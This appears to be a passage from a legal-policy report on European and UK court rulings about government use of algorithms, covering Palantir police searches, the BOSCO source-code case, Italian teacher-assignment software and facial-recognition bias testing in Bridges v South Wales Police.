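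In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU considered whether the screening went beyond what was strictly necessary, given the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. The directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria, which the court took to exclude self-learning systems that can change the assessment, its criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review".

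The judges also gave practical reasons. The directive requires an official to examine every hit before passing it on. That check is of little use if the official cannot find out why the program flagged the passenger, and the passenger would then struggle to show a court that the result was discriminatory. The check matters a great deal because at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

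Under the ruling, the units must still review their criteria regularly and use experience to reduce false positives. They must also take account of circumstances that suggest innocence. Suppose a unit flags people who pay cash for a one-way ticket on a route that traffickers use. An analyst who finds that many of them are seasonal workers may add an exception for people who make the same trip every year. If the software added that exception without human review, the criterion would no longer be one that the unit had set in advance, even if the result were fairer.

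The CJEU was more tolerant of secrecy than the Dutch judges had been. Authorities need not give a passenger the exact criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must explain enough about how the criteria and the program work for the passenger to decide whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, also emphasises this duty. The judge hearing the case must normally be able to examine both the criteria and the program. A vendor may therefore keep a screening product confidential from the public, but not from the agency or the courts.

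### Hesse and Hamburg: police data in one search

In the German case, the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform, from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state parliament did not pass a law specifically authorizing its use until 2018. Hamburg copied most of Hesse's wording into its own police law in 2019 but never used the power it created.

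hessenDATA automatically drew on three police databases. One of them held the files on all kinds of police business, including witness statements, complaints and reports on traffic accidents. Police could also add phone records and the contents of seized phones. About 2,100 people had access, and they used the platform in roughly 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these the police were trying to avert a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary searches to prevent serious crimes, and only the rules for these were before the judges.

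The German constitution protects a person's right to control the use of their data, which German lawyers call informational self-determination. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the judges held that combining stored data can intrude on that right more seriously than collecting it did, because a search across many files can produce a profile that no single file contained. How serious the intrusion is depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. The legislature can choose between two ways of keeping the power proportionate:

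- It can allow far-reaching analysis but only where there is an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state. Specific facts must show what sort of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who may be involved. General police experience is not enough.
- It can allow analysis at an earlier stage if the statute itself narrows the data and the methods. In that case it must expressly rule out self-learning systems.

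The laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed precautionary searches in "justified individual cases", with almost no limits on data or method. The judges declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. In the meantime, Hesse's police needed concrete grounds to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow, and they had to justify each search in writing. The ruling did not affect the power to search in order to avert a danger.

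Hesse could not defend its law by showing that hessenDATA did less than the statute allowed. The Bavarian research institute bidt explains in *Artificial intelligence in court* that Hesse used only an algorithm, but its legal basis was broad enough to cover AI, so the court set standards for AI as well. Hamburg had tried to exclude self-learning software by replacing "analysis" with "interpretation" in its law, but the judges saw no significant difference between the two words. An agency therefore cannot fix an overly broad statute by buying software that does less than the statute allows, or by telling the vendor to switch functions off.

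The judgment leaves room for self-learning systems in some police work, but requires "special procedural safeguards" because officials may be unable to check how the systems reached a result. The judges did not specify these safeguards. They also warned that a private supplier or foreign state might manipulate the software or access the data unnoticed. They accepted that conventional software with rigidly programmed functions can be just as hard to follow, since it may combine so many files in so many steps that neither the officer nor the person affected can see how it reached a result. In that case, the legislature must provide protection there too.

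### Why change without approval is a legal problem

Suppose a fraud model gives two points for a recent change of address. Overnight, a self-learning version raises this to five because several confirmed fraudsters had just moved. A tenant who moved last month now crosses the threshold. No legislature or agency chose the new weight, so its legal basis is doubtful. A caseworker who knows only yesterday's version will give the tenant the wrong reason. If the tenant appeals, the judge will need the version that was running that night, which may no longer exist.

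The courts differed on who has to set the rules beforehand. In France and under the passenger data directive, the public authority may choose the criteria within limits set by law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court demanded more from the legislature. If police want to search before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must contain the basic rules on data and methods. Officials may fill in the technical detail, but must document and publish it. The court explained that people rarely learn that police have analysed their data, so the ordinary courts hear too few cases to clarify a vague power over time.

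One could object that human investigators also change their criteria without asking anyone. A detective may start paying more attention to recent house moves after two such cases without being able to say why. The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with a version of this argument. Police have always combined information from different sources, and the older rules on reusing data worked tolerably well because officers could read only so many files. Software removes that limit. A bad weight in a state-wide system affects everyone in the database, far more people than a detective's bad hunch would. This justifies stricter rules for large systems, but it has little to do with whether they learn, since a fixed system of the same size can repeat the same mistake just as often.

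### Whether a fixed machine-learning model passes

The rulings do not rule out all machine learning. All three courts that addressed self-learning systems were concerned with models that change during use, but most machine-learning products can run with their settings frozen. The table shows how the rulings apply to each kind of model. It leaves out the Dutch case because the judges decided it on transparency grounds.

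| Kind of model | French decision without an official | EU passenger screening | German police search before an identifiable danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Allowed if the agency can explain how it works | Allowed if an official reviews each hit | Allowed if the statute limits data and methods |
| Fixed statistical model | Allowed if the agency can explain each result in detail | Unsettled | Unsettled |
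| Self-learning system | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

For passenger screening, the CJEU's wording is narrower than its reasoning. A frozen neural network does not modify its criteria, so the ban on unreviewed changes does not cover it. But officials may be no more able to explain its hits than those of a self-learning system, and the judges objected to hits that cannot be explained. Another Verfassungsblog post calls the ban's scope "debatable" but says the court clearly requires meaningful human intervention. It is safer for a buyer to assume that the model must be frozen and that the vendor must also show which features of a booking produced a hit.

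The German judgment leaves a different gap because it equates "self-learning systems" with "artificial intelligence" and contrasts them with software whose functions are rigidly programmed. A model trained on old police files and then frozen fits neither description well. The judges' concern about software that drifts away from what its programmers wrote partly applies to such a model, since nobody wrote its weights by hand, but its results are at least repeatable. A state that wants to use a frozen model for precautionary searches would be wise to define "self-learning" in its statute.

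Agencies can also use machine learning to look for criteria and leave the decision to written rules. Analysts might train a model on past fraud cases, find that two declarations rarely conflict unless something is wrong, and write a rule that flags the conflict. An official would approve the rule before use. This fits the French and EU requirements well, because people set the criteria in advance and can explain them. It is less accurate than using the model directly if the model's accuracy depends on combinations of dozens of small signals that nobody can put into a short rule. The official must also check the rule for bias, since a pattern in old investigations may reflect where inspectors chose to look.

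It is also unclear how closely an official must examine a change before approving it. A vendor could send an agency a new version every Monday with a report showing higher accuracy, and a manager could approve it in five minutes. That might formally count as validation, but it would hardly meet the French requirement that the authority be able to explain in detail what the algorithm did to a particular person.

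The Conseil constitutionnel returned to the subject in 2023, when it reviewed a law that let police test AI on camera footage at large events, including the Paris Olympics. The software would look for things such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, and the law excluded facial recognition. The judges upheld the trial, partly because people would keep control of how the software developed and changed. Such software depends on machine learning, so French law does not rule out machine learning as such.

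None of the four rulings concerned an LLM. A French agency that used one to make decisions without human involvement would need a contractual right to approve each new version from the vendor. It would also have to explain each result in detail, and it could not rely on an explanation generated by the model.

### What the limits cost

The governments argued that these restrictions would let serious offenders escape. Hesse pointed to the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group whose members murdered people across Germany for years while information about the crimes was scattered among different authorities. Hesse's police kept data in separate systems, each with its own users and rules, and the state said that ordinary searches were too slow to connect them when time was short. The judges accepted much of this and agreed that automated analysis could produce leads that no less intrusive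 method could find equally well.

They also recognised a conflict between the limits and the purpose of the software. An open-ended search is more likely to turn up signs of a crime that nobody suspects yet, but also more likely to draw in people who have done nothing to attract attention. If the police must have specific facts before they search, the rule will sometimes prevent them from finding those facts.

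The Dutch State gave uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and The Hague District Court accepted that the need to act was pressing. The State also has a serious argument for secrecy, because a fraudster who knew that a certain mismatch raised the score could correct one record and keep claiming. The argument is weaker for signs that are hard to fake, such as income that an employer reports directly, and it does not explain why the State gave the judges too little information to verify its description of the model.

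Neither government provided evidence of how much the software added. The fraud totals show the size of the problem, and Hesse's 14,000 cases a year show that officers found the platform worth using, but neither figure measures how many crimes or false claims the authorities would have missed without the software. The claimants in the Dutch case said SyRI projects had produced no results, and the court did not require the State to prove otherwise before using the system. The limits may leave many crimes and false claims undetected, but nobody has measured how many.

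Some of the limits may help the police. If five out of six passengers the software flags are of no interest, a review that removes most of these false matches saves officers from pursuing them. But the German interim rules restricted searches that Hesse's police had been making thousands of times a year.

### What governments did next

The Netherlands gave up SyRI. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had stopped using it in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and the government did not appeal. The judges left in place a separate provision that lets public bodies share data to fight fraud, so the State could continue to compare records, but it needed a better legal basis for any new system like SyRI.

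German legislatures rewrote the law, and police kept the software. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, read it as permission to go ahead within limits. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that he promised to add a legal basis for VeRA, Bavaria's own Palantir system, to the state's police law. Hesse revised its provision in summer 2023, before the court's deadline, and Bavaria passed its law in 2024.

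The dispute continued after the laws were rewritten. GFF, the civil-liberties organisation that had won its complaint against Hesse, filed a new one against Bavaria's law in July 2025. It had already challenged the law in North Rhine-Westphalia, which also uses Palantir software. Its main objection was again that police could search witnesses' and victims' data on grounds that were too weak.

Police in Baden-Württemberg caused a political row by signing a contract with Palantir worth about €25 million before the state had a law that allowed them to use the product. The Greens, who led the governing coalition, reluctantly agreed to the law, and the state parliament passed it in November 2025. By then the state had already committed to paying for the software, so rejecting the law would have been expensive. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, was meanwhile considering Palantir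 for the federal police. Opponents at the federal and state levels worried that German police would come to depend on an American company for a central tool and find it hard to switch, a concern that stricter search rules do not address.

The 2023 judgment changed the conditions under which police could use Palantir's product more than it threatened the sale. Some of the court's requirements do affect the software, which must let police label sensitive data, keep them out of certain searches and limit what each officer can see. But Hesse gave officers different levels of access before the ruling, and the judges objected that no law required it. The labels were missing largely because the police had not applied them to their own files.

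Bavaria went further in making the product auditable. It had the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology inspect the source code of Palantir's software, and the state's police reported in 2023 that the institute had found no hidden access. This shows that a vendor of police software can open its code to an outside expert and keep the customer. But it is poor evidence that the court's judgment led Palantir to open its code, because Bavaria had announced the inspection when it chose the company in 2022, a year earlier.

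## Spanish and Italian rulings on access to source code

Spain's government refused to show the source code of BOSCO, a program it had written itself to determine who gets a discount on their electricity bill. Civio, a non-profit group that monitors public institutions, spent seven years trying to obtain the code. Bavaria, by contrast, let an outside institute read the code of the police software it was buying.

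### A refusal without a reason

The discount, called the *bono social*, is a measure against energy poverty. Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, describes the scheme in the judgment that decided the dispute, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). "Vulnerable" consumers get 35 per cent off the energy part of the bill, and "severely vulnerable" ones, who have lower incomes, get 50 per cent. Most applicants must earn less than a threshold that depends on household size and can be higher if, for example, someone in the household has a disability. Large families, pensioners on the minimum retirement or incapacity pension, and people who receive Spain's minimum income benefit qualify whatever they earn.

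A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the details in BOSCO through the ministry's website. BOSCO checks them against official records and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, or that it could not complete the check. The company must follow the result. In November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified this as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

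Rule-based systems like BOSCO can output the reasons for their decisions more easily than other kinds of systems, but BOSCO gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check. The motive is sensible, since an electricity company does not need to know that a customer is a victim of domestic violence or what the household earns. But the ministry gave applicants no other way to learn the reason, so a rejected applicant who complains to the consumer authorities has to guess what went wrong.

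In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code of the version then in use (the program as its programmers wrote it), and any other document that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry then handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases, which show how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

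That year Civio publicized errors that, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, kept eligible people from getting the discount. It told the courts that BOSCO turned down widows who qualified and asked large families for a form of consent the rules did not require. Civio had found both problems without seeing the code.

In 2021 the first judge to hear the case drew the opposite conclusion from the same documents, holding that the functional analysis and test cases showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly, so the claim of errors had no basis. But a specification describes what a program is supposed to do. Suppose a programmer made BOSCO check first whether an applicant receives a minimum retirement pension and, if not, refuse without looking at income. The specification could still list both routes to the discount correctly, and the test cases might not include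 a widow with a low income and a different pension. Only someone who read the code, or happened to try that combination, would find the mistake. The Supreme Court later agreed that a functional explanation was not enough, because no one could use it to check exactly whether the program followed the law.

### The security and copyright arguments

Civio lost again on appeal in 2024. Both lower courts had accepted that the state owned the copyright and that disclosure would be dangerous. They relied on two expert reports for the second finding. In one, a government IT official warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw nobody else knew about, use it to reach records on disability or gender violence, and go unnoticed because the ministry would not know what to look for. In the other, the National Cryptologic Centre, a state cybersecurity body, said that revealing source code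 makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

The Supreme Court could not reopen the finding that disclosure carried a risk, because this type of appeal covers only questions of law, but it could decide whether the risk justified the refusal. Spain's transparency law allows a refusal only if it is proportionate, which means weighing the likely harm against the public interest in disclosure, and the appeal court had not done so. The Centre's warning also applied to every program, so accepting it as sufficient would have meant that nobody could obtain source code from a Spanish public body.

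The judges added that secrecy might not make BOSCO safer. Officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to write it more carefully, and independent readers may spot flaws early. The judges described these benefits, like the risks, as potential, and neither side had measured them. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. The judges were firmer that releasing BOSCO's code would not in itself reveal personal data, because the code contains instructions and no applicant's records.

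Civio had argued that the code was in effect a regulation, which cannot be copyrighted in Spain. The judges instead treated BOSCO as an ordinary computer program that belongs to the state, but they gave the copyright little weight. Copyright rewards authors and lets investors recover their costs, and those aims matter much less when a government writes a program because electricity law requires it to, and does not use the program to compete in a market. An agency could also reduce the risk of misuse by making the recipient promise to keep the code confidential or use it only for a limited purpose.

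That suggestion is in tension with the security argument. If only Civio may read the code and must keep it confidential, attackers learn nothing from it, but the many independent readers expected to find flaws never see it. An agency has to weigh secrecy against outside review. The order against the ministry imposed no confidentiality condition.

Several factors increased the public interest in disclosing BOSCO's code. The program decides claims to a social right by people with little money, and it does not explain its refusals. An error in the code affects everyone in the same situation, which the judges called a multiplier effect. Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. The duty to give reasons also applies to automated decisions, and according to the judges, the reasons for BOSCO's decisions are in the criteria written into its code.

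On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the ministry to give Civio the source code. By then the transparency council had changed its position on public algorithms in decisions from 2024 and had withdrawn from the case.

Under the judgment, transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and courts must weigh the interests in each case. An agency could still win if it can show a specific danger or if its software does not affect anyone's rights. Civio (2025) described the ruling more broadly, announcing that it now applies to any algorithm a public body uses that affects citizens.

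It is also unclear what, if anything, the code has revealed. Civio's online case file contains the functional analysis, the test cases and the judgment, but not the code, and its timeline ends with the ruling. Civio still writes there that access to the code would allow it to look for further errors. The known errors therefore came from the documents the council ordered released or from other evidence, and nobody has yet shown publicly that reading the code reveals more.

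### Italy: suppliers must accept transparency

Unlike the Spanish judges, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had to weigh a company's secrets when it considered disputes in 2019 over software that assigned teachers to schools.

Under a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry hired and transferred tens of thousands of teachers nationwide and relied on software to match them to posts. Teachers earned points for experience and qualifications and could list their preferred locations. Some were assigned posts far from home that they had not requested, while colleagues with fewer points got locations they wanted. The ministry could not explain how this had happened.

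In 2017, a court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of the transfer software, although a private company had written it. The ministry had offered a description in ordinary Italian, but the court did not accept it as a substitute. In judgment 2270/2019, the Council of State went further and considered whether the assignments themselves were lawful.

The court thought public bodies should use software for large, standardised tasks like this one, because it is quick and treats everyone by the same rule. But the judges regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to be able to show who designed it and how, what priorities it applied and which data it used, and a judge had to be able to review all of this. The formula also needed an explanation that translated it into a legal rule people could read.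 The teachers won because nobody could work out how the software had distributed the posts, which was enough to make the procedure unlawful.

The Italian and Spanish courts classified similar software differently. The Spanish court treated BOSCO's code as a copyrighted work, which the state had to disclose because the public interest outweighed the state's rights in it. The Italian court treated the algorithm itself as a rule, and a public authority can hardly apply a secret rule to people. The Spanish approach gives an agency more room to defend secrecy.

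In December 2019 the Council of State decided a further group of cases. Judgment 8472/2019 held that the software makers' confidentiality did not matter, because companies that supply such tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. The judges also required that an official be able to check and overturn the result, and that the software not discriminate. Under these conditions, they saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion.

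This is a much harder line on trade secrets than in Houston, where the judge left them intact. But the Italian reasoning has a gap, because a company that signed its contract before 2019, perhaps with a confidentiality clause, had not knowingly accepted disclosure. The judges dealt with this point in a sentence and did not discuss what disclosure might cost the supplier or whether the ministry might owe it compensation.

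Buyers can close this gap by writing the condition into the tender, because bidders can then decide whether to accept it and what to charge. Article 30 of Italy's 2023 procurement code requires public bodies that buy systems to automate their own purchasing to secure the source code, its documentation and anything else they need to understand how the system works. It also repeats the requirements of human control and non-discrimination from the teacher cases. It does not cover software for school postings or benefits, where the consequences for individuals are usually greater.

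### What companies have to explain too

In February 2025, seven months before the BOSCO judgment, the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about a private credit check. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy enough. The court explained what the GDPR means by the right it gives people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

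The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used to reach the result from the person's data, in terms the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could make little use of them. The judges suggested that a company might instead show how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, an agency could tell a rejected customer that the score would have been high enough without an old debt of €400 on file. The customer could then prove that the debt belonged to someone else.

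Austrian law had generally denied access to information that would expose a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide these disputes in advance with such a rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see and whether that includes the formula.

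These duties apply to banks and phone companies as well as ministries, so the ruling narrows the difference between public and private buyers of software. A vendor that sells automated scoring in the EU needs to be able to explain individual results even if it has no government customers.

The right in CK's case differs because it belongs to the person whose data the company used and concerns that person's own result. Civio, which had not applied for an electricity discount, wanted to know whether BOSCO treated thousands of other people correctly. It did not need to be an applicant, because Spanish law lets anyone request public information without giving a reason. The Tribunal Supremo noted that the GDPR's duty to explain an automated decision differs from a duty to hand over source code.

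### When the code does not contain the rule

A reader of BOSCO's code can compare each condition with the regulation because the rule is written out, unlike in a model trained on data. The code cannot show whether the tax office recorded an applicant's income correctly, though, and the reader has to trust that the ministry released the version it uses.

Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO judgment, calls deep learning very accurate but relatively opaque in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* (2026), since it is hard to tell how each piece of data affected a prediction.

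A hypothetical program rates how well a jobseeker fits a vacancy. It multiplies months out of work by one weight and training courses taken by another, adds the products to get *z*, and converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Two employment offices run identical code on the same person, who has been out of work for 10 months and has taken 2 courses. Both give each course a weight of 0.5. The first office's model has learned a weight of −0.2 for each month out of work, so *z* is −2 + 1 = −1 and the score is 0.27. The second office's model has learned a weight of +0.1, so *z* is 1 + 1 = 2 and the score is 0.88.

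Someone who read only the code would know that both offices consider unemployment and training. They would not know whether a long spell without work helps or harms a candidate, because the learned weights, also called parameters, are in a separate file. Publishing the parameters of this tiny model would show which it is. A large neural network may have millions of parameters, and an expert who has them all may still be unable to identify which ones explain a decision.

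A reviewer also cannot tell from the parameters where they came from. If employers in the old records seldom hired people over 55, the model may have learned to rank them lower, even without data on age, because a long career strongly suggests an older candidate. To detect this, a reviewer needs information about the training data or the chance to run the model on pairs of candidates who differ in only one respect.

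| What the agency discloses | BOSCO or another rule-based system | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional description | What the program should do | What the model is for and which data it uses |
| Source code | The rules it applies | How it runs, but not how it weighs the data |
| Parameters | Normally part of the code | Enough to repeat a result, often not to explain it |
| Training data | None | Possible sources of error and bias |
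| A chance to run test cases | Whether results match the law | How results change when one fact changes |

When a trained model makes the decision, the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for CK is therefore more useful than source code, at least to an individual applicant. It is less useful to an organization like Civio, because a thousand individual explanations may each look reasonable while the model still disadvantages older applicants as a group.

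The privacy argument is also harder to dismiss for trained models. The judges could easily reject it in BOSCO's case because the program's code was separate from the records it processed. Training data usually consist of records about real people, and a trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of them. An agency could reasonably refuse to publish the data and offer summary statistics, test results or supervised access instead.

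### Galicia's job-matching model

Civio has now asked for a model of this kind, from the AI system that the government of Galicia, in north-western Spain, uses to connect unemployed people with job offers. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that the regional government and the region's transparency commission are both refusing to share the model, and that Civio has taken the case to Galicia's high court. In September 2026 the government and the commission argued that publication would make them lose their "return on investment" and cause unspecified security problems.

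The BOSCO judgment largely answers the security claim, because the judges refused to accept a danger that could apply to any software. The investment claim is less settled. The judges gave the copyright in BOSCO little weight because the state had written the program to carry out a legal duty, not to earn money. A government that plans to license its model to other regions, or whose contractor owns the model, could argue that disclosure would destroy something of commercial value. A Spanish court might answer, as the Italian judges did, that a supplier to public authorities accepts disclosure, but the BOSCO judges did not say so.

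Galicia could also argue that a job suggestion matters less than a benefit, because nobody has a legal right to a suggestion. The Spanish judges did stress that BOSCO decides on a social right. But a jobseeker whom Galicia's system never recommends may lose chances of work without knowing it, and so has less opportunity to complain than someone who is refused a benefit.

The Dutch State argued in the SyRI case that people will game a system if they know its criteria. That concern hardly arose with BOSCO, because the law already sets out the conditions for the discount. The lower courts had mentioned the state's inspection and control functions, but the Supreme Court dismissed the point because they had not explained how disclosure would harm those functions. A job-matching system may be more exposed, since a candidate who knows which words raise the score can add them to a CV. Whether that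 justifies secrecy depends on the feature. If completing a useful course raises the score, the agency should want people to know.

An agency can also hand over only what it has. Spain's transparency law covers information that a public body holds and has produced or acquired in its work. This includes a program that a company wrote, if the agency has a copy. But many vendors now run their models on their own servers and let customers send queries. An agency with such a contract may have a user manual and a record of results but no parameters or code, however strongly a court favours disclosure. Access then depends on whether the agency asked for them when it bought the system.

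## Bridges v South Wales Police and the testing of facial recognition

South Wales Police licensed facial recognition software from NEC, apparently without knowing what data the company had trained it on. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took the force to court with support from the campaign group Liberty. NEC refused to release details of the training data. In 2020 the judges accepted that NEC might have understandable reasons for refusing, but held that the police still had to find out for themselves whether the software was biased.

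### From a face to an alert

In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by. The software finds each face, converts its features into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face on a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score that reaches a set threshold triggers an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether colleagues should speak to the person. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the customer change it. NEC's NeoFace is a fixed statistical model, and the company releases a new version about once a year.

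South Wales Police used NeoFace about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Its watchlists usually held between 400 and 800 people. The system immediately deleted data from faces that matched nobody on the list. Bridges said the cameras had captured his image twice, in a Cardiff shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. On the day in the shopping street, the software reported ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police arrested two people.

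### What the police had done wrong

Bridges lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

The first problem was that the rules left too much to individual officers. Both sides agreed that the police had a common-law power to use the system. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, also requires rules clear enough to limit officials' discretion, and the judges found none on who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. Besides wanted suspects and missing people, the force's list could include anyone "where intelligence is required", which in effect meant anyone who interested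 the police. The force's documents only described the kinds of event where it had used the system, and did not require, for example, reasonable grounds to think that people on the list would be there. The judges said that published local policies could supply the missing rules, whereas Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later required a statute to set the basic limits on police data analysis.

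The second failure, in the data protection assessment, followed largely from the first. Before high-risk processing, police must assess the risks to people's rights and set out how they will address them. South Wales Police had carried out an assessment and concluded that its use of the system would respect Article 8. The judges found that officers had too much discretion, so that conclusion was wrong and the assessment had not dealt with the resulting risks.

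The third breach was of the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. A shop that uses NeoFace must not discriminate either, but it has no general duty to investigate the risk in advance. Bridges did not claim that NeoFace was biased, and he did not have to, because the duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision. The question was whether the force had taken reasonable steps to find out if the software was biased.

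The police replied that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges pointed out that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that the force could not learn from these checks whether the software itself was biased. A constable, Dominic Edgell, had also reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5 per cent of the false ones concerned people classed as "white north European". But Edgell did not know who had walked past without triggering an alert. About three of the false alerts involved people from other groups. If 3,000 people from those groups had passed the cameras, the rate would be one false alert per 1,000 people, but if only 300 had passed, it would be one per 100. The force could not calculate the actual rate because it had deleted the data to protect people's privacy.

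The judges sided with the police on proportionality. They thought the effect on each passer-by was negligible and did not carry more weight because the cameras scanned many people. They still declared the force's use of the system unlawful, the only remedy the parties had asked for, but did not ban the technology.

### NEC's secret and the police's duty

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence for Bridges. He explained that a system trained on an unbalanced set of faces can make more mistakes with some groups than with others. He said nobody could confirm whether NeoFace had this problem without at least knowing how many men, women and people of different races were in its training data.

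Paul Roberts, who ran the facial recognition business at an NEC subsidiary, answered that the exact make-up, size and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He said only that the set contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from different parts of the world. Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias.

The judges did not decide which expert was right. NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", they wrote, but it "does not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty". The police could not meet that duty by trusting the vendor's assurances, and they had never satisfied themselves, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias.

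The court's reference to independent verification gave the police a way to check the software for bias while NEC kept its training data secret. A tester can run the software on photographs of known people and count how often it mistakes one for another, without seeing the training data. Testing works better here than for the DNA software in *Pickett*, because a face match is either correct or incorrect. But while a test can show that the software makes more errors with one group, it can't show why, and perhaps only the vendor can fix the cause.

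### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose a wanted man walks past in poor light and scores 0.59 against his own photograph, while a stranger scores 0.57 against someone else's. A threshold of 0.56 flags both, 0.58 flags only the wanted man, and 0.60 flags neither. No threshold is right for everyone in a crowd, because some strangers score higher than some people who are on the watchlist.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, measured this trade-off for NeoFace. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the rates. The table applies them to a hypothetical day on which 100 people on a 10,000-image watchlist and 30,000 other people walk past the cameras.

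| Threshold | Found, of the 100 on the list | Missed | False alerts among the 30,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94 | 6 | About 20 |
| 0.60 | 85 | 15 | About 4 |
| 0.64 | 79 | 21 | About 1 or none |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.60 spares about 16 people a false alert but means the system misses nine more wanted people. Police looking for a suspected murderer may accept more false alerts than police looking for people with unpaid fines. A force that keeps the default setting leaves this policing decision to the vendor.

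### How NPL tested NeoFace

In July and August 2022, 405 acting-agency extras and volunteer police cadets walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Most walked past about ten times. NPL later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. Police had never used a list longer than 10,000, but a longer list produces more errors to study. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so Mansfield could scale the results down for shorter lists.

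NPL added the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist to count missed matches, then removed them to count false matches, so that any alert for a volunteer was a mistake. The next table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched at least once against the full watchlist.

| Threshold | Women | Men | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 16 | 17 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
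| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers made 29 per cent of the walks and white volunteers 45 per cent. At a setting of 0.56, the higher number of false matches among Black people was statistically significant. At NEC's default of 0.60, it was not statistically significant. Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.60 and recommended using that setting or a higher one.

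But at 0.60 the software had wrongly matched only six people, none of them white. Six people are too few to establish or rule out a difference between groups. The difference in missed matches fell just short of statistical significance. At the same threshold, with slightly looser settings for detecting faces, NeoFace recognised Black women on 83 per cent of their walks and the other groups on 90 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5.1 per cent of the time, and NPL's cut-off was 5 per cent.

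The police and their critics emphasised different parts of these results. Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* stressed that the software has settings at which the differences between groups are not significant. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, read the study as confirming that the technology has race and sex biases and noted that reducing them depends on the settings the police choose. Both descriptions are accurate. NPL did not test whether officers would catch the software's mistakes.

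The study also covered searches with still photographs, including ones an officer takes of someone in the street. NeoFace ranked the right person first in every one of these searches, but everyone in that test was in the database. The police version also had no threshold for a match, so a search for somebody who is not in the database still returns the nearest faces, and the officer has to reject them all.

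### Whether the judgment changed the police or the vendor

The timing suggests that the judgment contributed to the testing. In August 2021, a year after the ruling, the Home Office funded London's Metropolitan Police to test facial recognition for accuracy and fairness, in a study that included South Wales Police. The study measured what the judges said the Welsh force had failed to check. But the judges had not ordered a test, and the Metropolitan Police was not a party to the case. Civil society groups, community leaders and policymakers had also been calling for a test, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed the study as a response to those calls.

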